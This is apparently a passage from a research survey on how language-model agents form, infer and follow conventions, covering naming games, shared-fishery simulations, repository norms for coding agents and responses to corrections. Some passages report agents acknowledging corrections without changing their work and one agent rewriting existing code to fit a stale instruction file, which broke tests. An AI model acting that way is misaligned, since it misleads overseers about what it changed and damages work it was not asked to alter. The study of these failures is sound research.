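Neither benchmark has a human baseline. A person might also miss two or three demonstrations among 27 messages, especially with no reason to look for them. Without human scores on the same chats, nobody can tell whether the 37 percent score with the plain prompt reflects a weakness specific to language models or is about what a new group member would score.

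## Naming games in which agents settle their own convention

In the tests so far, the rule existed before the newcomer arrived, but a naming game starts without one, and the agents can get one only by adjusting to each other. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of the same model. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its own last five meetings, including both choices and the points. Its prompt tells it to maximize its points and describes a game with one partner, so it doesn't know that there is a group.

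Groups of each of the four models settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so by population round 15. If a population round is 24 meetings, as in the researchers' later papers, each agent had taken part in about 30 meetings by then.

### Three rounds by hand

The researchers measured how often Llama 3.1 70B makes each choice after each possible history, so a small game is easy to follow. Suppose four agents choose between only two letters, Q and M. Each percentage is how often the model makes that choice, given what the agent remembers.

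| Round | Agents | Their choices | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q (49%) and M (51%) | −50 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | M (51%) and M (51%) | +100 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | M (95%) and M (99%) | +100 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | Q (99.5%) and M (99%) | −50 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | M (100%) and Q (84%) | −50 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | M (85%) and M (99.9%) | +100 |

The model nearly always repeats its letter after a match and usually switches to its partner's letter after a mismatch. Agents 1 and 2 therefore trade letters after the first round. Three of the four agents choose M in every round, and the single Q passes from agent 1 to agent 2 to agent 4. If agents followed this rule exactly and looked only at their last meeting, the group would never settle, because each mismatch would swap two letters without changing the totals. To settle, agents also have to weigh earlier meetings. An agent that has met M four times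 and Q once can then stay with M, and the single Q disappears.

The same figures show how a group can come to favor one letter. After two mismatches, agent 2 chooses M in the third round 85 percent of the time. If everyone had chosen the opposite letter in the first two rounds, agent 2 would choose Q only 45 percent of the time. The model is neutral at the start but treats the two letters differently once it has a history.

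### Collective bias and committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, a preference that appears in groups even when individual agents have none. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with chance, yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

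The researchers then tested how firmly a settled group keeps its letter. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always choose the other. The table shows how many such agents it took to get the rest to switch.

| Model | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
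| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. The models' thresholds vary too much for one figure to describe them, and 16 agents out of 24 are a majority. The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents.

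### Whether the models already knew the outcome

The smaller of two objections that Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* is that the simulation code makes agents keep only the matched name after a match, so it is trivial that they repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the game and explains agreement within a pair, not across a group. Later work also suggests that the rule isn't essential. In the version of the game that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, agents chose from all ten letters at every meeting, and most letters still fell out of use.

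The main objection is data leakage, meaning that the models' training data included research on such games. The reply breaks it down into three premises:

1. The models recognize a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice.
2. They know from training that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy.
3. They know that such games end in agreement, and so they agree.

To support these premises, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and identified the best move. They predicted the ending less reliably, though many still got it right. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the names would not help, because the payoffs would still reveal which game it is, and that convincing evidence would require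 a completely new game or strict control over the training data.

Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that models may recognize the game but deny that this explains the results. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, every model answered one player, so the predicted outcome was that two partners would lock in their first successful choice. If every agent did that, different pairs would lock in different letters and the group would never agree. They also point out that an agent reciting the textbook answer would keep the established letter, whereas agents facing committed minorities gave it up. Textbooks also don't predict specific results such as Llama 3.1 abandoning Q for M.

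The objection shows that convergence alone is poor evidence of a new social ability, since most of the models could describe a sensible strategy in advance. But a model that recognizes a game may not use that knowledge when it plays. The reply is a good argument against the idea that the models memorized the group's final outcome. It doesn't rule out that each agent follows a memorized strategy, such as choosing whatever its partners have chosen most often lately. That strategy would also lead agents to adopt the convention of a large enough minority.

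For in-context induction, the important distinction is between the strategy and the letter. Training may supply the strategy, but it can't tell an agent which letter its recent partners used, so the agent has to get that from its history. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found evidence that agents do this. They compared two simple models of how an agent values a letter. One uses the average points the agent itself has earned with the letter. The other uses b, the share of remembered meetings in which the partner chose it:

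value = 100b − 50(1 − b)

The second model predicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices better at every memory length. The agents seem to have based their choices more on what others did than on which of their own past choices had been rewarded.

Agents can also agree without learning anything from each other, if they all start out preferring the same name. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with open models that all saw the ten names in the same order. Conventions seemed to form with no negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. The original study had shuffled the list at every meeting, so a shared name order can't explain its results.

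Recall is a bigger problem in games with a well-known human result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, and people still tend to reject low offers. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting, so they should have refused anything lower. Only one of twelve models, the only one trained to reason, used 40 points as its cutoff. Flint Ashery and colleagues also say that leakage may spoil the ultimatum game, and that they chose a game with interchangeable names partly to avoid it.

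### Large groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that as groups grow, repeated runs stop producing the different winners we would expect if the winning letter depended on early luck. They used two words at a time, which allows at most 1,365 different memories of up to five meetings. For each memory, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, then simulated groups from these probabilities without running the model again.

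When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups settling on "African" rose from 63 percent in the smallest groups shown to 100 percent in the largest. Above some threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

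The reason is that luck averages out. The researchers describe a very large group with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term subtracts agents whose memory changes from k, and the double sum adds those whose memory becomes k. The equation has no random term, so groups that start with the same mix of memories also end with the same mix. The model's own tendencies, contained in P, then determine which convention wins.

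Real agents may meet only a few others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks, using the same extracted probabilities. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks, but the winning word rarely changed. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o groups chose "she" when everyone could meet everyone, but "he" when each agent had only four neighbors.

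A committed minority's position in the network mattered much more. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had few connections.

Memory can hinder agreement, because agents may remember names that others have since dropped. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave each of 16 agents three neighbors. In networks without tight clusters, partners matched 99.6 percent of the time by the end when agents remembered two meetings, but only 85.2 percent when they remembered ten. In more clustered networks, longer memories made groups settle sooner, but often on different names in different parts of the network. Agents that linked separate parts matched their partners less often than others in the same network.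 A newcomer placed there would have the same difficulty, since its neighbors follow different conventions.

### Norms and social scaffolding

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, November 2026) proposes three tests for whether a shared behavior is a norm. The behavior must become more uniform across the group. Members must keep it uniform by affecting something that matters to each other, such as points. Groups in similar conditions must also be able to end up with different behaviors. Anagnou and Salge call a behavior social scaffolding if it passes the first two tests but every group ends up with the same one. Their example is high-speed trading, where competition pushes every firm toward the highest possible speed and no market settles on a slower one.

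By these tests, the ten-letter game with 24 agents produces a norm, but only weakly, because some letters win more often than others. Above the threshold size, groups fail the third test and the result is social scaffolding. The two-letter game already fails this test with 24 Llama 3.1 agents, since all 40 groups chose M.

The distinction matters to a tester who wants to separate inference from a model's built-in preferences, although a newcomer loses 50 points for a mismatch either way. If groups of agents running the same model always settle on M, a newcomer running that model may tend toward M for the same reasons. Its compliance is then weaker evidence that it learned from the group than it would be if the convention could have turned out differently.

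Anagnou and Salge also point out that the experimenters gave the agents their reason to conform by awarding points. The game therefore can't show which conventions models would form or enforce without that reward. The penalty differs from most sanctions because nobody decides to impose it, and it falls equally on the agent that departs from the convention and the one that follows it.

### A shared fishery with a familiar norm

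*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that share a stock of fish, which regrows after each round but collapses if they take too much. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, sees how some of the others are doing and may give up some of its own resources to punish one of them. The agents then propose group norms in words and vote on them. They receive no table of payoffs and have to learn from results. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapses or an agent starves.

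When fish regrew quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agents typically lasted about 30. When fish regrew slowly, larger models did better if the agents started with altruistic beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs.

Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly because models might otherwise retrieve a strategy from training. But ordinary training text also contains the advice to take less, since overfishing is a standard example of how self-interest ruins a shared resource. Some agents also received that advice as a starting belief. The norms that groups proposed differed more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts, and models from the same company tended to resemble each other, which the researchers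 attribute to training.

Recall is therefore much harder to rule out here than in the naming game, where "M" has no moral appeal. A fairer test would include a fishery where restraint is harmful, or an arbitrary rule such as fishing only on even-numbered rounds. The role of punishment is also unclear. Removing it made cooperation collapse among simple rule-based agents, but the researchers report no such comparison for the language models. Nor does any agent have to infer the winning norm, since the group announces it to everyone.

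### Joining a convention already in force

None of these experiments adds a newcomer with an empty memory to a settled group, but the measured choices of Llama 3.1 suggest what would happen. If the group uses M, the newcomer would pick M at its first meeting about half the time. Either way, it would see its partner choose M. The combined probabilities for a match and a mismatch imply that it would choose M at its second meeting 97 percent of the time.

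Agents can adopt a name this quickly because the game removes most of the difficulty of learning a house rule. The agent knows that only the letter matters, so there are no irrelevant habits to copy by mistake. It also sees exactly what its partner chose and gets a score immediately after every meeting. In NormGym, by contrast, a newcomer has to work out which feature of a move breaks the rule.

Forming a convention is also easier than adopting one, because a group forming its own can drift toward whatever its members find easiest, while a newcomer has to follow the existing convention even if it goes against that tendency. This can be hard. Llama 3.1 groups that began with Q switched to M, even though every agent remembered only successful meetings with Q. A newcomer to a group that uses Q might likewise pick up the letter in a meeting or two and later drift away from it.

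## Unwritten conventions in code repositories

Coding agents regularly work on projects that already have their own conventions. A software project keeps its code, tests, documentation and past changes in a repository, and an agent contributes by submitting a patch, a set of proposed edits. Automated tests show whether the patch works, but it can pass every test and still break the project's conventions. The maintainers, who run the project, can penalize this by rejecting the patch or sending it back. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) describes a reported problem in the web framework Django that stayed open for nearly ten years. When someone submitted a new patch, the developers compared three solutions in light of design constraints that the original report had left implicit.

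These practices differ between projects, so an agent can't infer all of them from general knowledge of good programming. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 823 mandatory policies from the documentation of 12 projects, and only 12 of the policies closely resembled a policy from another project. Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. No fixed habit can satisfy both projects, as with the opposing chat customs in SCENE.

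### Two patches that passed their tests

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two working patches that each broke a rule. In one, Qwen 3.5 Flash extended a grouping function in Jinja, a Python library that generates text from templates. It wrote new tests, updated the function's description and passed all 171 checks. But it didn't add the entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires in the changelog, the project's running list of changes.

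In the second case, DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. The library's encoder can't process text containing surrogates, which are halves of two-part character codes. The existing function catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek added a way to encode text in overlapping chunks. Its patch passed all 18 checks, even though the new code called the encoder without this recovery step.

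The changelog rule is written down, though not in the task description, so the agent only has to find it. The Tiktoken rule appears only in the code and its comment, so the agent has to infer that any new code that sends text to the encoder needs the recovery step.

Agents often fail to look for written rules. Dang and colleagues gave agents links to each project's policy documents and told them to read these first. The agents tried to open a document in only 28.9 percent of runs, and broke 43.1 percent of the policies that applied. In a second condition, which serves as a stated-rule control, the agents had all the policies in a local file and still broke about 34 percent, only about a fifth fewer. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule helped much more in NormGym, but the model had only one rule to follow there, whereas about 23 policies applied in a typical coding run.

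The file helped most with conventions that models were unlikely to know already. With one of the two agent frameworks, adding the file raised compliance with policies on packaging and describing changes from 60 to 87 percent, while compliance with policies on programming style rose only from 84 to 85 percent. Dang and colleagues attribute the small difference on style to models already knowing those conventions from training.

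### How RepoNorm infers a rule from code

He and colleagues built a system called RepoNorm that collects a project's rules before any coding task begins. It represents each norm in four parts:

n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the required behavior, s is the scope (the files it governs), c is the condition that activates it and e is any exception. For example, the written instruction "For new tests, use pytest" has "use pytest" as its behavior, the test folder as its scope, adding a test as its condition and no exception. Without the condition, an agent might conclude that it should convert all the old tests too.

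Jinja's filters are functions that transform values in a template. To infer an unwritten norm for them, a language model first reads the code and finds that the filters `first` and `random` both return an "undefined" value, which represents a missing result, when their input is empty. It then proposes a broad rule that every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns "undefined" for empty input.

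An ordinary program lists all the functions in the relevant file, so the model can't choose only examples that fit the rule. The model inspects these functions, or a sample if there are too many, and labels each one as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. Two counterexamples show that the rule is too broad, so RepoNorm narrows it to filters that select an element from their input, then checks again.

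| Filters | Result for empty input | Under the broad rule | Under the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `first`, `last`, `random` | Undefined | Support | Support |
| `min`, `max` | Undefined | Support | Support |
| `sum` | Its starting value, normally 0 | Counterexample | Outside the scope |
| `join` | Empty text | Counterexample | Outside the scope |

RepoNorm doesn't treat `min` and `max` as independent evidence, because they share a helper function. An ideal learner likewise gives less weight to copied detours, because they aren't independent evidence either.

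A learner can save any rule by repeatedly excluding its counterexamples, so RepoNorm allows only one such revision at this stage and one more in a final check. The narrower Jinja rule also makes sense beyond the cases that led to it, because an empty list has no element to select but can still have a sum of zero. The broad rule, with `sum` and `join` listed as exceptions, would fit the existing code equally well. But if an agent later added a filter that multiplies numbers, the broad rule would require it to return "undefined" for an empty list, while the narrower rule would allow it to return 1, by analogy with `sum`.

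The final check can also use the project's history. In Jinja, an earlier change moved some of these filters and kept their treatment of empty input, which supports the rule. RepoNorm accepts a norm only if the current code or documents support it and no important conflict remains. It then labels the norm as required, recommended or merely observed. The Jinja norm is "observed" because consistent code shows what the developers did, but not whether they would reject a patch that did something else.

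### What changed when agents received the rules

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on RepoNormBench, a set of 121 coding tasks from six Python projects, with 160 reference norms they had compiled separately. Three models attempted every task with and without RepoNorm's written norms. The table shows the average percentage of applicable norms that the models' patches followed without and with RepoNorm, and the relative change. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs and style, while behavioral norms cover how the program works. The third row covers both types.

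| Norms | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 33.8 → 49.2 (+45%) | 32.2 → 43.4 (+35%) | 25.3 → 33.3 (+32%) |
| Behavioral | 96.5 → 96.0 (−0.4%) | 94.8 → 93.8 (−1%) | 87.6 → 90.3 (+3%) |
| Not stated in the task | 52.1 → 61.3 (+18%) | 50.1 → 55.8 (+11%) | 43.4 → 49.7 (+15%) |
| All | 65.6 → 72.6 (+11%) | 63.9 → 68.7 (+7%) | 57.6 → 63.4 (+10%) |

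General documentation from another automated system, CodeWiki, changed overall compliance by between −3 and +1 percent, so the gains don't seem to come merely from giving the models more to read. But even with RepoNorm, the models broke more than half of the contribution norms.

The table provides less evidence about norms that are visible only in code. The Tiktoken rule is a behavioral norm, and the models already followed nearly all behavioral norms without help. Most of the improvement came from contribution norms, many of which, like the changelog rule, may be written down somewhere in the project. RepoNorm may therefore have helped more by finding written rules than by inferring unwritten ones. The researchers didn't test the two parts of the system separately.

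The share of patches that passed all functional tests rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. DeepSeek's gain came closest, with a p-value of 0.052 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.575 after. Few patches both worked and followed every applicable norm. DeepSeek produced ten such patches with RepoNorm and four without it.

GPT-6 Astra judged 86 percent of a sample of 300 norms that RepoNorm had accepted to be correct in every part, but RepoNorm's accepted norms fully covered only 22 percent of the 160 reference norms. When an automated reviewer admitted more of RepoNorm's uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 53 percent and precision fell to 75 percent. By contrast, the learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* found most of the real norms but also accepted many false ones.

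### Rules prepared in advance and rules inferred on the job

A coding agent with RepoNorm reads rules that a different model worked out before the task, whereas a newcomer in NormGym has to infer the rule during the episode. The compliance scores therefore show how well agents find and follow stated rules. The evidence about inference is in the precision and coverage figures, but the model may have recalled some norms instead of inferring them, because Jinja and Tiktoken are public projects that it may have seen in training. RepoNorm limits this by requiring evidence from the repository for every norm.

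Preparing rules in advance also avoids one difficulty in NormGym, where a newcomer can overlook counterexamples to its belief. RepoNorm shows the model such counterexamples and prompts it to say what they imply.

*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that derives rules from a project's history. The agent attempts an old task without seeing the solution, compares its patch with the one the project accepted, and writes down what it should have done. After 24 such exercises, the agent was more accurate in three of four setups at choosing which files to edit, but the test had only seven new tasks.

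Agents can also pick up a convention during a task. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add a function to a small web application. They studied six choices where both options pass the tests, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. When the repository had no similar functions, the agents all had the same default for each choice and used it in 359 of 360 runs. When it had six similar functions that all used the opposite option, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs.

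Recall can't explain this switch, because the agents' own habits would have led them to do the opposite. However, the task description included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, a hint comparable to the one that helped some models in LoSoNA.

The agents' choices depended much more on where the examples were than on how many there were. The new function was for tasks, and the application already had three functions for tasks and three for projects. When the two groups followed different conventions, agents adopted the less usual option in 96 percent of runs if the task functions used it, but in only 4 percent if the project functions did. This may be a sensible inference about scope, since a convention for tasks need not apply to projects.

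Another result looks more like copying from a template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the less common style for field names in 11 of 15 runs when there was one example of it in the function that lists tasks, but never when there were two examples in the functions that create and update tasks. Listing tasks is the closest match to the new function, which retrieves a task, so Sonnet may have copied the style from that file.

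Nobody in this experiment objects to either option, so it can't show whether agents distinguish conventions that maintainers enforce from ones they just happen to follow. In real projects, some of the evidence about which conventions are enforced comes from code review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that people enforce project-specific conventions when reviewing agents' patches.

### Conventions that projects now write down

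Many projects now write instructions for agents so that they have less to infer, usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads before it starts. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found such a file in 26.3 percent of them, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. About three quarters of the repositories with a file had rules on code conventions, and about 60 percent had rules on testing. The next table shows how common some specific requirements were, as percentages of the files with any rule on the subject.

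| Subject | Convention | Files requiring it | Files prohibiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Add tests along with changes | 28.2% | 1.9% |
| Messages describing changes | Use a standard structured format | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| Messages describing changes | Credit the AI agent | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Descriptions of submitted patches | Explain how the change was tested | 27.2% | 4.4% |
| Descriptions of submitted patches | Disclose the use of AI | 5.7% | 1.9% |
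| Descriptions of submitted patches | Include release notes or a changelog entry | 3.5% | 0.3% |

These figures are approximate because language models classified the statements. On a sample of 60 statements, a human reviewer agreed with the models about the broad subject area half the time or less, depending on the model.

Agents may still have to infer when a written rule applies. About 54 percent of repositories with instructions include at least one exception, but 74 percent of individual directives include no reason. An agent that doesn't know why a rule exists has to guess whether the rule applies to a case the file doesn't mention.

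Stating a rule is nevertheless more reliable than demonstrating it. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where all the existing code followed the opposite convention. The agents produced a working, compliant patch in 59 of 60 runs when a written rule explicitly took priority over that code, in 38 when the task description included a code example, and in none when they had no guidance.

Compliance is less even in ordinary use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' real contributions with the instruction files in force at the time. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. Part of this split is an artifact, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one contribution, so their compliance rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. Some of the compliance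 may also be recall rather than a response to the file, since the study doesn't show what the same agents would have done without it.

A written rule can also remain in place after the practice it describes has changed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might tell agents to report messages with `print` when all the existing code used `logging`. Two agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

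These agents may still have inferred the current convention. Xu and Wu argue that models learn in training to give instructions priority over the contents of files they open, partly as a defense against malicious text. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. The same sentence would mislead an agent if the maintainers had just adopted a new rule and not yet updated the old code.

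## Corrections given in words during a task

When a project's instruction file is missing or out of date, an agent may learn of a convention only when a maintainer objects to its work. The agent can use the correction to repair that work, to infer the general rule behind the objection, and to apply that rule to a new case.

An agent's repair of an error after a correction is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence of learning. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) describes the same problem in language teaching, where it is hard to tell whether a student who immediately repairs an error has acquired the correct form or is only imitating it. An agent may also store a correction and not act on it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with the Mem0 memory system still violated 57.5 percent of the applicable checks on users' preferences.

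### One correction and five possible rules

Suppose a coding agent saves a currency-conversion script in a folder named `shared`, and a maintainer replies, "Not in that folder." The agent moves the script to `tools`, and the maintainer is satisfied. The correction could express at least five rules, which differ in what they allow the agent to do next.

| Possible rule | Save another script in `shared` | Save a new price list in `shared` | Edit an old price list in `shared` | Save a script in `reports` |
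|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this script was misplaced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No scripts in `shared` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All scripts go in `tools` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No new files in `shared` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents may not change `shared` | No | No | No | Yes |

Moving the script to `tools` satisfies all five rules, so the repair can't show which one the agent inferred. A tester would need all four new cases to tell the rules apart, since leaving out any one would make two rules look the same.

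The correction is still more useful than a bare "no", which could have been about the script's name or its code. It identifies the location as the problem but doesn't show how widely the rule applies. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in an experiment where a teacher stated half of the rules only in part. The researchers made sure that a full correction elsewhere mentioned the color in each of these rules, because the agent could not have learned the rule otherwise.

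### Acknowledging a correction and acting on it

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied whether models drop their first interpretation after a user corrects it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash requests with several plausible readings and resolved the ambiguity in a later turn. In their opening example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem on a failed launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the optimistic tone it had chosen for the board.

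The main dataset contains 290 such tasks in writing, planning and coding. Lin and colleagues call what remains of the first reading contamination, which they define in the abstract as

contamination = max(0, support for the old reading − support for the new reading)

where support is how well the final answer fits a reading. In practice, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer for traces of the old reading in its wording, meaning or structure. In a program, for example, a function might still have the inputs that the first reading called for. This standard is stricter than the formula, which gives zero to any answer that fits the new reading at least as well as the old one. Most contamination was slight or absent. With the plain conversation history, the average score was 0.18, and only 1.2 percent of answers scored 2 or more.

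The judge also recorded whether the model acknowledged the correction in words and whether it changed its behavior. The last column of the table is calculated from these two rates, which limit how often a model could have acknowledged a correction without changing its behavior.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Average contamination | Acknowledged but did not revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 | 0 to 5.7% |
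| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 | 3.1 to 6.7% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 | 7.1 to 13.6% |

In coding, the models acknowledged more corrections than they acted on. In writing the reverse was true, and in at least 10.3 percent of cases a model revised its answer without mentioning the correction. A tester who checks only for acknowledgment would therefore count some corrections the model ignored and miss some it followed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because a writer can change an early assumption locally, while a programmer has already built it into interfaces and data structures.

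A revised answer can still be wrong. When the ambiguous request came first, only 24.4 percent of coding answers satisfied the clarified request, compared with 69.3 percent of writing answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0 percent of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may come from a general sensitivity to where information appears in the prompt.

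In a small additional test, the model was told to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer. Its success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and measured contamination fell to zero. The supplementary tests, including this one, had only 200 trials in total, so the improvement in success could be due to chance. The main results also come from two related models, one of which was the judge.

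All these figures measure how well a model repairs the one memo or program that was corrected. No later task tests whether it has learned what this user means by "review".

### How much information a correction carries

In group chats, models made repairs more often after direct callouts than after mockery, perhaps because a callout identifies the offense. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) varied the content of feedback more systematically. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others, from 30 short descriptions. A program tested each pattern on 24 strings. The model had up to four attempts in every row of the table except the first.

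| Feedback after a failed attempt | Tasks solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None, with only one attempt | 5 (17%) |
| The number of failed tests | 7 (23%) |
| A general request to correct itself | 8 (27%) |
| Up to four strings that the pattern got wrong | 27 (90%) |

With only 30 tasks and one model, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a 20-task gap between giving counterexamples and giving only an error count is too large to be luck. A counterexample shows whether the pattern is too broad or too narrow and gives the model a specific case to fix.

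The counterexamples also come from the same 24 strings that determine success, so after three rounds of feedback the model could have seen half of the test. A separate run with up to seven attempts solved all 30 tasks by this measure. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for more strings on which the model's pattern and the reference pattern disagreed, and gave the model up to two more chances to repair its pattern. After these repairs, 23 of the 30 patterns had no remaining mismatch. Since a pattern is a rule for sorting strings, this search is a better test of whether the model found the right rule.

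One task shows why rereading the instructions may not help. The description asked for a string that contains "dog", a character or a numeral. The model's pattern accepted any text with "dog" in it, which follows the natural reading of the description. After further counterexamples, the model's revised pattern accepted only the word "dog" or a single letter, digit or underscore. The reference pattern seems to follow a convention that the description doesn't state, much like a house rule.

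Feedback adds less when the model can find the mistake from what it already knows. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers, such as a wrong name or a reversed cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7 percent of them without feedback and 90.9 percent when a user pointed out the problem but didn't give the solution. The model may have made many of the fixes without feedback by recalling the correct facts.

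General advice to be careful also helps less than specific information. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a model playing games had often misread evidence in its own records. A note stating the fact it had missed improved its next step, but five sentences of advice to check did not. A larger package that included such notes produced no detectable gain over whole games, so improving the next step may make little difference to the rest of a task.

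In the folder example, the maintainer could have written, "The price list can go in that folder, but the script can't." This would eliminate two of the five rules, the ban on new files and the ban on changes by agents.

### Where the correction appears

A correction's effect can depend on where it appears in a conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model called a tool, such as a parcel tracker, and received an error. The researchers could add a note that described the failed call and said whether to retry it, change it or stop and tell the user.

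The clearest comparison uses errors that no retry could fix, where the right response was to stop. The last two rows of the table used the same note.

| What Llama-3.3-70B saw | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| The failed call and error, with no note | 95% |
| The note attached to the user's original request, with the failed call removed | 2% |
| The failed call and error, followed by the note in a new user turn | 100% |

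With the note in the original request, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 trials, even with "Do not call any tool again" added. It stopped in 59 of 60 trials when a new user message followed the failed call.

This extreme result is specific to a few models. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the average difference between the two placements was close to zero. But most models responded better to guidance outside the tool's error message. After a temporary error, Qwen3-8B correctly repeated the call 8 percent of the time when the guidance was at the end of the error message, and every time when it was in a note in the user's request. The note also restated the error and replaced the failed call, so the two conditions differed in more than position.

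In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models named and rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from an outside source than when the identical text was part of their own reasoning. When it was part of their own reasoning, they often still reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which is another reason not to assume that acknowledging an error is the same as correcting it.

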